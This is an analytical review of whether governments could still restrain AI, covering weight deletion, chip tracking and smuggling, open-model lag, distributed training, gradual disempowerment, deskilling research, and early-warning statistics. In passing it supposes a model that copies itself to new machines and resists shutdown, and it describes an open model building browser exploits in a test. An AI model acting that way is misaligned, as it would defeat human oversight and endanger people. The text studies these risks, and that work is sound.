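Nobody can recall a better algorithm once other researchers know it. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If it continued to fall at these rates, a thousandfold reduction would take between about 1.7 and 6.3 years.

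| | 3 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| The computation needed halves every | 7.6 months | 2 months |
| It falls a thousandfold in | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
| A task for 100,000 chips becomes a task for one in | 10.5 years | 2.8 years |

The last row assumes the same type of chip and training time, and it ignores the limited memory of a single chip. Barnett thinks limits on computation would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. At the low rate, governments would have about a decade before that happened, and they could lower the limit every year or so. At the high rate, a limit would be sixty times too high after one year.

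The high estimate comes from Barnett's colleague Aaron Scher and is for "catch-up" progress, meaning progress in matching capabilities that some model already has. It therefore better indicates how fast others could copy a dangerous model than how soon the first one will appear. Both rates are also for progress without restrictions on research, which would presumably slow it if they worked.

A trained model is harder to contain than an algorithm because it is ready to use. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers make many copies during ordinary training because they spread the weights across many chips and regularly save intermediate versions. A developer ordered to delete a model could keep a copy, and even an honest developer could not prove to a rival state that no copies remained. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an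 unsolved problem. Tamper-proof logs would help, but someone might still extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider.

While only one company holds a model's weights, a government at least knows whom to watch. Once the company publishes them, thousands of people may have copies, and no one has a list of those people. If the model could also copy itself to new machines and resist being shut down, governments might have to consider extreme measures. Barnett cites a RAND report that examined shutting down the global internet and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded.

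### How concentrated are the chips?

Barnett argues that tracking is still feasible because relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power. There is good evidence that ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

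The evidence about individual sites is weaker. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, have a combined capacity equal to about 27 per cent of the AI computing power in use. The big companies own many other sites, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of chips to owners outside its main categories. A government could probably find most of the chips by asking a few companies for their records, but to inspect those chips it would have to visit far more than 60 sites.

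Even if a tracking system finds a high share of the world's chips, the rest can be enough for a hidden project, which needs a certain number of chips regardless of the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, into China by the end of 2025. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The central figure is only about 3 per cent of the world's stock, but it is more than six times the 100,000 chips in Barnett's larger example. It also implies a world stock of about 22 million, so a system that found 99 per cent of them would miss 220,000.

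If the percentage of chips missed stays the same, the number missed will grow. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024.

These figures don't show that restraint is already infeasible. The smuggled chips went to many buyers, who would have to bring them together or link them over a network to train a frontier model. The United States has lost track of the chips, but China's government could look for them if it joined an agreement, and it would have more power to do so than American customs officers have.

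### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

If a company trains a dangerous model and keeps the weights private, governments may have some time before anyone publishes an equally capable one. Estimates of that delay depend on the test:

- Across many kinds of task, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.
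- In cybersecurity, the British government's AI Security Institute, AISI, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a more recent estimate of six to seven months.
- The American government's testing centre, CAISI, placed the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models.
- *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones.

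The difference between public and private tests suggests that some open models do better on questions their developers could see in advance, so the longer estimates may be more accurate. On any of these estimates the delay is under a year, which would be of limited use to a government that needed several years to negotiate a treaty.

Open models already have abilities that nobody can withdraw. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users, then built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. These attacks fall well short of a catastrophe, but governments would be no better able to recall a later open model that could cause one.

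The lag could change, however. Companies choose to publish weights, and governments could forbid them to publish those of the most capable models. A limit on training computation would also apply to open-weight developers, who could not legally catch up with a model whose training had exceeded it.

### Training without a large data centre

Distributed training spreads the work over many machines in different places. The main obstacle is communication, since the machines normally have to share their results after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a simple version of distributed training would take about 5,000 years to train a model with 671 billion weights over ordinary home connections. Researchers have reduced the communication needed by letting each machine take up to 500 steps before sharing its results, with only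 a small loss of quality, and by compressing what it sends.

At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest frontier runs. Their computation had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, training over the internet would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that such projects will gather enough chips to do so this decade.

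Several projects have since reported progress. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, covered a distributed run for a model with 72 billion weights, and Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes training at the scale of 100 billion. Macrocosmos points out that each participant in the 72-billion run needed eight high-end chips, at about $50 an hour, so almost nobody could join. That would help inspectors, who would be looking for fairly unusual machines. But *Agora* (2026) describes a public run that split a model among many different machines and got results close to those of centralised training, even when machines dropped out. No single owner was in charge, so a government that wanted to stop such a run would have no company to send the order to.

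Comparing distributed runs with the frontier may also understate the problem, because a dangerous model might not need frontier amounts of computation. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is roughly a quarter of the figure for GPT-4, which came out in 2023 and scores far lower on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The largest distributed runs at the end of 2025 used up to 6 × 10²³ operations, about a tenth as much as Kimi K2.5. If they grew 20-fold a year, they would close that gap in about nine months. Distributed training is less efficient, so an equally good model would need more computation, but distributed projects could still train one years before they reach the frontier.

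### Would less be enough?

Much of Barnett's argument depends on the regime he chose. The deadline depends on how strong the regime is, just as the deadline for catching Davis's falling ball depends on the strength of the net. Governments might find a stronger regime or might not need to restrain as much.

Verification could improve. Future chips could report their location and stop working if someone tampered with them. Satellite images and records of electricity use could reveal hidden data centres, and a limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters would make distributed training harder. Barnett discusses all of these and wants governments to pay for more research. Also, nobody has proved that verifiable deletion is impossible. But better technology would help least with chips already sold, which lack the new features.

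States have also accepted intrusive inspections by rivals they distrusted. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites. Barnett treats this as a reason for hope. It is a fair precedent for inspecting data centres, which are large and hard to move, but a poorer one for model weights. A few hidden warheads would not have changed the balance between two countries that had thousands, whereas one hidden copy of a dangerous model could defeat the purpose of an agreement.

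Governments might also be satisfied with less certainty. Barnett accepts that his analysis is less relevant to governments that would rely on legal liability or on companies' reports about their own safety measures. An imperfect limit can still cause delay. If a hidden project could gather only 1 per cent of the computation it needs, it would have to wait for algorithms to become a hundred times more efficient, which would take 4.2 years at the low rate and 1.1 years at the high one. Whether that delay is long enough depends on how people use it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, treats restraint as one of three factors in developing AI safely, alongside progress on safety and better evaluation of risks. If the other two improve quickly, a short delay could help a great deal.

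People who fear premature restriction can accept all fifteen pathways and still oppose the regime, because it would give governments power over who may own large numbers of chips and what researchers may study, and might enlist internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett says the steps he recommends now, such as tracking chips, would cost relatively little and would not amount to a halt. Critics can reply that a government equipped to enforce a halt is more likely to order one, even when the danger is small.

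### Thresholds that nobody can see

Barnett concludes that no reliable indicators precede a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Before a developer trains a model, nobody knows what it will be able to do. Nobody can yet measure whether a system is capable enough to start developing dangerous successors by itself. Governments might learn only afterwards that they had crossed a threshold, so Barnett advises them to act early.

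His definition of a dangerous model includes any system that can "substantially aid" the development of a directly harmful one. Developers already use AI in their research, and on a broad reading of "substantially" some current models might qualify. Governments would then have to monitor how models are used, and the cheaper option of monitoring only training would be gone. On a narrower reading, that option is still available. Better data on chips would not settle which reading is right, because the disagreement is about how much a model can help before it should count as dangerous.

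Barnett's conclusion is stronger for some pathways than for others. Researchers can roughly estimate how many chips smugglers have moved, how far open models lag and how fast distributed training is growing. They can therefore tell whether restraint is becoming harder, but they don't know the values at which it would become infeasible.

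## Could society become unable to give AI up?

In one of Barnett's political pathways, society comes to depend on AI. This could happen without any AI system resisting control. People could still switch the systems off, but the harm from doing so would grow each year, and people might have less and less say in the decision.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could happen. It argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote, boycott and strike, but more because these institutions can't work without people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, who might leave, refuse orders or rebel. A company needs workers, and customers with wages to spend. Even a harmful ideology can't spread unless enough of its believers stay alive.

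AI could remove governments' dependence on taxes from workers. A government that gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep workers healthy, educated and willing to pay. If AI does most of the work and wage taxes supply only 5 per cent, the government loses little revenue by neglecting them. The closest existing example is the rentier state, which is funded largely by oil or similar income and so needs less from its citizens. Such states are often less accountable to their people, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

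Each step towards dependence could look sensible to the people taking it. Companies that insist on human decisions may lose business to faster rivals, and states may fear falling behind other states. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them. Companies can also spend their AI profits on influencing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, because people would no longer have the economic and political power to reverse it. They believe that people can still intervene, but that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

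According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI alone would not meet this standard. Modern societies depend on electricity, for instance, but people still decide how to produce it and who may sell it.

### Would people let it happen?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages could disappear but doubts that everyone would lose power. Somebody would own the AI systems and receive the income from them, and governments could tax anything the systems earned for themselves. Well-aligned AI could invest people's money and warn them of trouble. Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a small group of owners and officials. He guesses that, if researchers solve alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about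 a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Jan Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Another defender of the argument added that people who lose their savings can live on their wages, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. Kulveit also expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution, not the person nominally in charge. Similarly, British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but he has little say in how they spend the money. One reader objected that English kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, which suggests that today's rulers would notice the threat and fight back.

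Davidson's objection matters less to people outside the small group. As with the ruler whose AI systems enforce a constitution, the owners would not have reached a point of no return, but everyone else might have.

Davidson also argues that a gradual process would give people time to understand the problem and respond to it, and that they could use AI to help. That is a good reason to wait if people notice the loss while they still have the power to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would, because the economy might seem to thrive and people might grow richer even as they made a smaller share of decisions. Davidson tried to construct the most convincing version of this story and found it more plausible than expected. In that version, people prefer AI systems that flatter them, and companies stop selling systems that give unwelcome warnings. Neither side has evidence about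 whether people would notice the loss in time to reverse it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh, who describes accumulating harms, include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise, protest, vote and sometimes fight, and these reactions can slow or reverse a trend. But Jedlička also warns that conflict over AI could do great damage before the technology is especially advanced. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer the objection by arguing that AI-run police could predict and suppress unrest, though a government would need to acquire such a force before the public turned against AI.

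### A model of lost skill

People might also become unable to give AI up because they have forgotten how to do the work. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with an equation for skill:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks they delegate to AI. The first half of the equation describes learning. People learn faster if they do more of the tasks themselves (1 − D), if they have more left to learn (1 − H) and if they already have some skill to build on (H). The number ε, set at 0.01, allows for a little learning from scratch, through training or education. The second half describes forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The rates of learning and forgetting are α and β.

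Learning nearly stops when skill is close to zero because the equation multiplies learning by existing skill. Park and colleagues justify this with the example of a surgeon, who can't learn advanced operations before basic ones. With their baseline α of 0.05 and no delegation, people with half of full skill gain about 0.013 per unit of time. People with no skill gain 0.0005, about one twenty-fifth as much.

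In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own skill, and also when other people delegate. Delegation erodes skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so people delegate even more. The system has two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation, the other with no skill and total delegation. In this "enrichment paradox", a better AI can leave people less able. The name comes from ecology, where giving prey more food can destabilise the populations of both prey and predators.

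Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps to find the critical level of capability. When capability (K) was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. Average skill ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, at 0.16 when K was 0.90 and at 0.05 when K was 0.95. They place the critical level at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply. When they changed the other settings, the critical level stayed between roughly 0.82 and 0.92.

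In the equations without randomness, the skilled state remains stable until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues explain the earlier collapse as noise-induced tipping, in which random variation pushes people across the boundary between the two states. The figure of 0.85 therefore depends partly on how much randomness the researchers added. It may also depend on people's starting skill, which was about 0.80.

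Park and colleagues estimate K for real models by dividing each model's test scores by those of human experts. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Taken literally, these values would mean that AI passed the critical level more than three years ago. Park and colleagues treat them as upper limits, since tests can overstate what a model can do at work.

### How slow is the recovery?

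Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but their equation does not support this at its baseline settings. The table shows how long recovery takes if people completely stop using AI.

| Skill left when people stop using AI | Initial gain per unit of time | Time to regain half of full skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 92 |
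| 0.05 | 0.0029 | 55 |
| 0.10 | 0.0050 | 42 |
| 0.25 | 0.0098 | 21 |

Park and colleagues give two other figures for recovery from zero skill, about 2,000 units in one place and 78 in another. The larger figure comes from dividing 1 by the initial gain, which ignores that learning speeds up as skill returns.

The baseline unit of time also has no fixed length. If the unit is a week, 92 units is less than two years, but if it is a year, 92 units is 92 years. Suppose the unit is a month and people delegate everything for ten years. With the baseline β of 0.03, their skill falls from 1 to about 0.03. If they then do everything themselves, they reach half of full skill in about five and a half years and 95 per cent of it in about ten. A hospital or a power grid would suffer badly during that decade, but the loss of skill would be reversible.

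In the model, the harder problem is staying away from AI. If people with almost no skill can use an AI with a K of 0.9, delegation grows again at about 45 per cent per unit of time, far faster than they can relearn. Returning to dependence is then a choice, as at the soft point of no return. The model also assumes that social pressure never reverses, so even if K fell to zero, people in the dependent state would keep delegating to a useless AI because everyone else did.

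### Which results did they test?

The two stable states, the sudden collapse and the slow start to recovery all follow from the form of the equations. Park and colleagues used data mainly to estimate how quickly people forget. They took one reported decline each for students, endoscopists, drivers and pilots, and chose the forgetting rate, β, that reproduced it. They acknowledge that any single decline can be matched this way. The original study of drivers reported a correlation between using satellite navigation and losing spatial memory, which Park and colleagues converted into a decline of about 30 per cent.

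Their larger test used mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. The skill equation accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in 102 results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with only three fitted parameters. But the test measured delegation by internet adoption rather than AI use. Average scores across the rich countries fell from 500 to 472, much too small a drop to show whether skill would collapse beyond a threshold. Curriculum changes and the pandemic may also have contributed to the drop. Park and colleagues say that the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not their thresholds, and they call the critical level a hypothesis.

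They also tested a common objection, that people who delegate one task can become better at another. In the model, this happens only while AI is good at the first task and poor at the second. Requiring people to do some work without AI helps for longer. With K at 0.9, doing a fifth of tasks unaided almost doubles the final level of skill, but only from 0.16 to 0.31, where 1 is full skill. To keep about half of full skill, people have to do two-fifths of the tasks themselves.

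### Do doctors lose skills?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can highlight possible adenomas, growths that may become cancerous. In a 2025 study of four Polish centres, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards.

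A fall of about a fifth would matter to patients. But the doctors were still using AI for their other patients, so the study could not show whether their skill would return if they stopped. The centres also became busier, so the doctors may have missed more because they were tired. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, classes the result as a signal, meaning that it rests on a single study or a design open to other explanations. The review concludes that existing studies don't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

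In a newer trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did withdraw the software. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
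|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had it, but almost none of the gain remained once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between the doctors. This counts against the idea that a period of AI use necessarily destroys skill. The study can't rule out a moderate loss, because the results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, and three of the inexperienced doctors did no more than 25 procedures each in the last phase.

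The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. The Polish doctors may have searched less carefully on days without AI because they had grown used to its help, and that habit could fade if the AI were permanently removed. Neither study followed anyone through years of near-total delegation, which is when the model predicts the worst losses.

Skills that people never acquire may be a greater concern. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish secondary-school students access to GPT-4 during four 90-minute mathematics sessions. The students scored 17 per cent lower than a control group on later exams without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm. These students had failed to learn new material rather than lost an old skill, and a teacher could teach them that material again. The problem would be much harder to correct if a whole profession trained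 this way and the older members who could teach the missing skills retired.

### Bans and outages

Italy provided an unplanned test of what happens when people lose access to AI. After the country's data protection authority objected to how ChatGPT handled personal data, OpenAI blocked Italian users at the end of March 2023. It restored the service about four weeks later, after making changes.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Interest in tools for evading internet blocks rose at the same time, so some of the recovery probably came from people who had regained access to ChatGPT. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 users,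 they found that less experienced programmers produced more during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The initial drop therefore looks like a brief disruption while programmers adjusted, and it may not have affected all of them.

ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so most programmers hadn't had time to forget how to work without it. A ban now would affect far more people, some of whom have never done their jobs any other way. The Italian case does show that a government can remove a popular AI service and later allow it back, and that users can easily get around a ban that covers one country and one company.

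Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao studied the American stock market during ChatGPT outages and found that people traded less, especially in companies with fresh news. This is good evidence that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news. The finding is weak evidence about whether they could learn to manage without it, because anyone who expects a service to return within hours has good reason to wait.

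### The model that users wanted back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users objected. Some had built their work around the older model, and others described losing a friend or companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still mean several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead.

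The first attempt shows that attachment can defeat a technically trivial correction. The company only had to delete an option from a menu, but it gave way to its customers in less than a week. The second attempt shows that the resistance was not permanent. Most people had moved to newer models in the six months between the two attempts, and the company was willing to disappoint the rest.

For people who had grown attached to GPT-4o, its loss may have been painful, and also final because OpenAI did not publish the model's weights. But society had not given up AI, since almost everyone who lost GPT-4o could use its successor in the same app. Withdrawing every comparable model at once would be a far harder test of whether society could give up AI, and no country has tried it.

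### Silicon Boundaries

None of these cases measures how much dependence a whole society can tolerate. A project at the University of Oxford and Theia Finance Labs aims to measure this. Jakob Thomä and Ben Caldecott launched it in March 2026 with a report, *Understanding, anticipating, and managing the societal instability*, that draws on the idea of planetary boundaries. Environmental scientists use that idea to define limits on nine processes, such as climate change and freshwater use, within which humanity can operate safely. In 2025 they judged that the world had crossed seven of these limits.

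A silicon boundary is the threshold at which AI and related technologies, including social media, add more to instability than they bring in benefits. Thomä and Caldecott sort the boundaries into nine categories:

- information integrity and shared reality
- social cohesion and connectedness
- political stability
- economic participation and the distribution of income
- physical and mental health
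- safety, security and the state's monopoly on violence
- financial stability and the misallocation of capital
- rights, consent and human dignity
- environmental sustainability.

Society can cross a silicon boundary without reaching a point of no return, because costs can exceed benefits for a while and then fall below them again, as they might if a school banned phones after its pupils' results declined. The researchers say only that crossing a boundary can, in some cases, trigger irreversible change. The headline of their press release, Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), suggests a closer connection than the definition does.

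In the release, Thomä says that the thresholds shift with how people use the technology, what safeguards exist and what alternatives people have. Better regulation and stronger institutions move them further away. Thomä contrasts this with the climate, where "the physics does not negotiate", and gives 1.5 and 2 degrees of warming as examples of clear physical thresholds. But governments agreed on these limits, and treating them as physical is the confusion that Kopp and colleagues complained about.

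A moving threshold can still be useful if people can locate it at a given time, but the project can't yet do this. The March report puts question marks where a climate chart would have 1.5°C, and describes its definitions and thresholds as under preparation. Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries*, the project's current page, lists 45 boundaries and says the team is still defining workable thresholds and developing indicators. Until the team publishes some, nobody can use the framework to tell whether a society has crossed a boundary or how far away one is. The page also covers the downsides of using too little AI, so a finished framework could be used to warn against excessive restriction as well as excessive use.

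One boundary on the list concerns AI systems that nobody can recall, such as agents that run on a blockchain (a shared database with copies on many computers and no central operator). This boundary directly affects whether mistakes can be corrected, and it may not need a numerical threshold. Before deploying such a system, its developers can ask who would be able to turn it off. That question is much easier to answer than how much loneliness or political division a society can withstand.

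## Do statistical warning signals work, and could they work for AI?

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for early warning signals, measurable changes that appear before a system crosses a threshold, even when nobody can locate the threshold itself. The best-studied signal is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears certain kinds of tipping point. Researchers have seen it in controlled experiments, but it has a poor record outside them, and most developments in AI don't meet the conditions it depends on.

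### How slowing down appears in data

Suppose random disturbances keep pushing a system away from its resting state:

dx = −κx dt + σ dB

Here x is the distance from the resting state, κ (kappa) is the rate of recovery, and σ dB stands for disturbances of constant strength σ. Researchers usually can't observe κ directly, but they can estimate two quantities that depend on it. The first is autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the one before it, which equals exp(−κ) for measurements one unit of time apart. The second is variance, which measures how widely x fluctuates and equals σ²/2κ.

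| Recovery rate κ | Time to recover halfway | Autocorrelation | Variance, relative to κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.82 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 10 |

Autocorrelation rises because a system that recovers slowly is still close to where it was at the last measurement. Variance rises because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded.

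Most of the slowing in a system's recovery can come late in its approach to a tipping point. In the tipping equation dx/dt = x − x³ + λ, the recovery rate near the lower state is 3x² − 1. This rate falls from 2 when the pressure λ is zero to zero at the threshold, λ = 0.385, but it doesn't halve until λ reaches 0.27, about 70 per cent of the way there.

It also takes a lot of data to tell real slowing from chance. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) derives a formula for the length of record needed. By that formula, to detect from the variance, with 95 per cent confidence, that the recovery rate κ has halved, an analyst needs a record about 110 times as long as the system's original recovery time (1/κ). That is about two years for a system that recovers in a week, and more than a century for one that recovers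 in a year. Detecting a tenfold fall in κ requires almost as long a record, because a system that recovers slowly produces fewer independent fluctuations.

Warning signals can also stop being reliable before the system reaches the threshold. In one of their simulations, the pressure took 110 years to reach the threshold, and each measurement of variance used 50 years of data. Rising variance was a reliable warning only between about 47 and 16 years before the threshold. After that, a random shock would on average tip the system in less than the 50 years each measurement covered.

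### Experiments and false alarms

The best evidence for the method comes from experiments. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews cases in which researchers pushed yeast and cyanobacteria towards collapse and saw recovery slow down as expected. In a larger experiment, researchers added a predator to a lake and compared it with a neighbouring lake. The researchers in all these cases already had good reason to think a threshold existed, and they could repeat the experiment or compare it with a control.

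The review also describes missed warnings and false alarms. In one model of a population under attack from predators, variance falls before the population collapses. In another, variance and autocorrelation both rise even though the decline is smooth and has no threshold.

A warning method's false alarm rate is the share of stable systems it flags, and its missed alarm rate is the share of systems approaching a threshold that it fails to flag. Making the method more sensitive reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured this trade-off using a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas and an Antarctic ice-core record of the start of an ice age. For each, they fitted one equation for a stable system and another for a system approaching a threshold. They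 then simulated 500 records from each equation and tested how well two methods could tell them apart. One method looks for rising variance, and the other fits both equations to a record and compares how well they explain it. The table gives each method's false alarm rate when it is set to detect 90 per cent of the systems approaching a threshold.

| Data | Measurements | Rising variance | Comparing equations |
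|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 93% | 0% |

An alarm that went off at random 90 per cent of the time would also catch 90 per cent of transitions and have a 90 per cent false alarm rate. Rising variance was therefore little better than chance for the water fleas and no better for the ice core. When Boettiger and Hastings held the false alarm rate to 5 per cent, rising variance caught 25 per cent of transitions in the simulated population and about 5 per cent in the other two. Comparing equations caught 61 per cent in the simulated population, 34 per cent for the water fleas and 100 per cent for the ice core. Boettiger and Hastings regard all these results as a best case, because the simulated records follow the assumptions the methods rely on.

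An alarm's value also depends on how common real transitions are. Suppose that 10 out of 100 systems are nearing a threshold. With the water-flea figures for rising variance, the alarm goes off for 9 of those 10 and for 73 of the 90 stable systems. That makes 9 of the 82 alarms real, so an alarm raises the chance that a system is nearing a threshold from 10 per cent to only 11 per cent.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

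Tests on past disasters can make warning signals look better than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares relying on such tests to the prosecution's reasoning in a Californian criminal case. The prosecution argued that a randomly chosen person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching a description, so the defendant, who matched it, was almost certainly guilty. The state's supreme court overturned the conviction in 1968. In a city of millions, several innocent people might match a description, so a rare match doesn't by itself prove guilt.

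Boettiger and Hastings simulated 1,000 populations in constant conditions, so none was approaching a threshold, but 266 collapsed by chance. Those 266 were more likely than the rest to show rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand. A population that goes extinct by chance usually does so in a quick run of bad luck, which makes successive measurements more alike and increases the variance.

These signals were false alarms, even though the populations did collapse. When the signal appeared, each population still tended strongly to return to its normal size and was unlikely to die out. Someone who studied only bankrupt companies or fallen governments could likewise mistake false alarms for real warnings if they didn't check how often survivors had shown the same signs.

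### Dating the collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The best-known attempt to predict a date from slowing down concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC). Scientists have monitored it continuously only since 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used a substitute that goes back to 1870, the surface temperature of part of the North Atlantic minus twice the global average. They found that its variance and autocorrelation had risen above their earlier range since about 1970. They fitted an equation with a threshold and calculated when the circulation would reach that threshold if the pressure kept rising at a constant rate. In their preprint, they estimated that the collapse would occur around 2057.

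The published version gave a range of 2025–2095. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024), in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*, then disclosed two coding errors. Correcting them moved the range to 2037–2109. This change was modest compared with what critics found when they altered the assumptions.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, applied the method to simulated data from a system that had no threshold and could not tip. The method gave a collapse date every time, because its equation assumes that a threshold exists. Even for a system that can tip, the date depends on how the pressure will change. The warming effect of carbon dioxide has risen roughly in a straight line since 1850, but would keep doing so only in an extreme scenario in which fossil fuel use grows rapidly. When Ben-Yami and colleagues tried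 other temperature records and indirect measures of the circulation, the predicted dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, reanalysed the original temperature series with a slightly more general equation that allows a threshold but doesn't require one. The new equation fitted the data at least as well as the original and predicted that the AMOC would keep weakening without collapsing. They also removed the original calculation's penalty on small values of one parameter.

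| Analysis of the same temperature series | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, preprint | 2057 | 2034–2128 |
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, corrected | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Without the penalty | | 2042–2834 |
| Without the penalty, with improved code | | 2042–5108 |
| Bayesian version, with a weaker assumption about the parameter | 2122 | 2055–2512 |
| More general equation | No collapse | |

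Morr and colleagues also tested the method on simulated records with known true dates. A 95 per cent range should contain the true date in at least 95 per cent of cases. For some settings, the original code's ranges almost never contained it, and those from an improved version contained it only 45 per cent of the time.

None of this shows that the circulation is safe, and the critics don't say it is. In *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) found slowing down in four sets of ocean temperature observations. The signal emerged in the 1990s in the observations but only in the 2040s in a detailed climate model, which suggests that the model's circulation is too stable. Ben-Yami and Boers co-wrote this paper, so they accept slowing down as evidence that the circulation is losing stability, but the paper warns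 against extrapolating the signal to predict a tipping date.

Others doubt the danger itself. *Atlantic circulation could be more resilient to global warming than was thought* (2025), a comment in *Nature*, discusses an analysis that found a total collapse unlikely this century. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions whether simulated collapses are lasting shifts between two stable states rather than temporary responses. If they are temporary, the predicted dates were calculated with the wrong equation.

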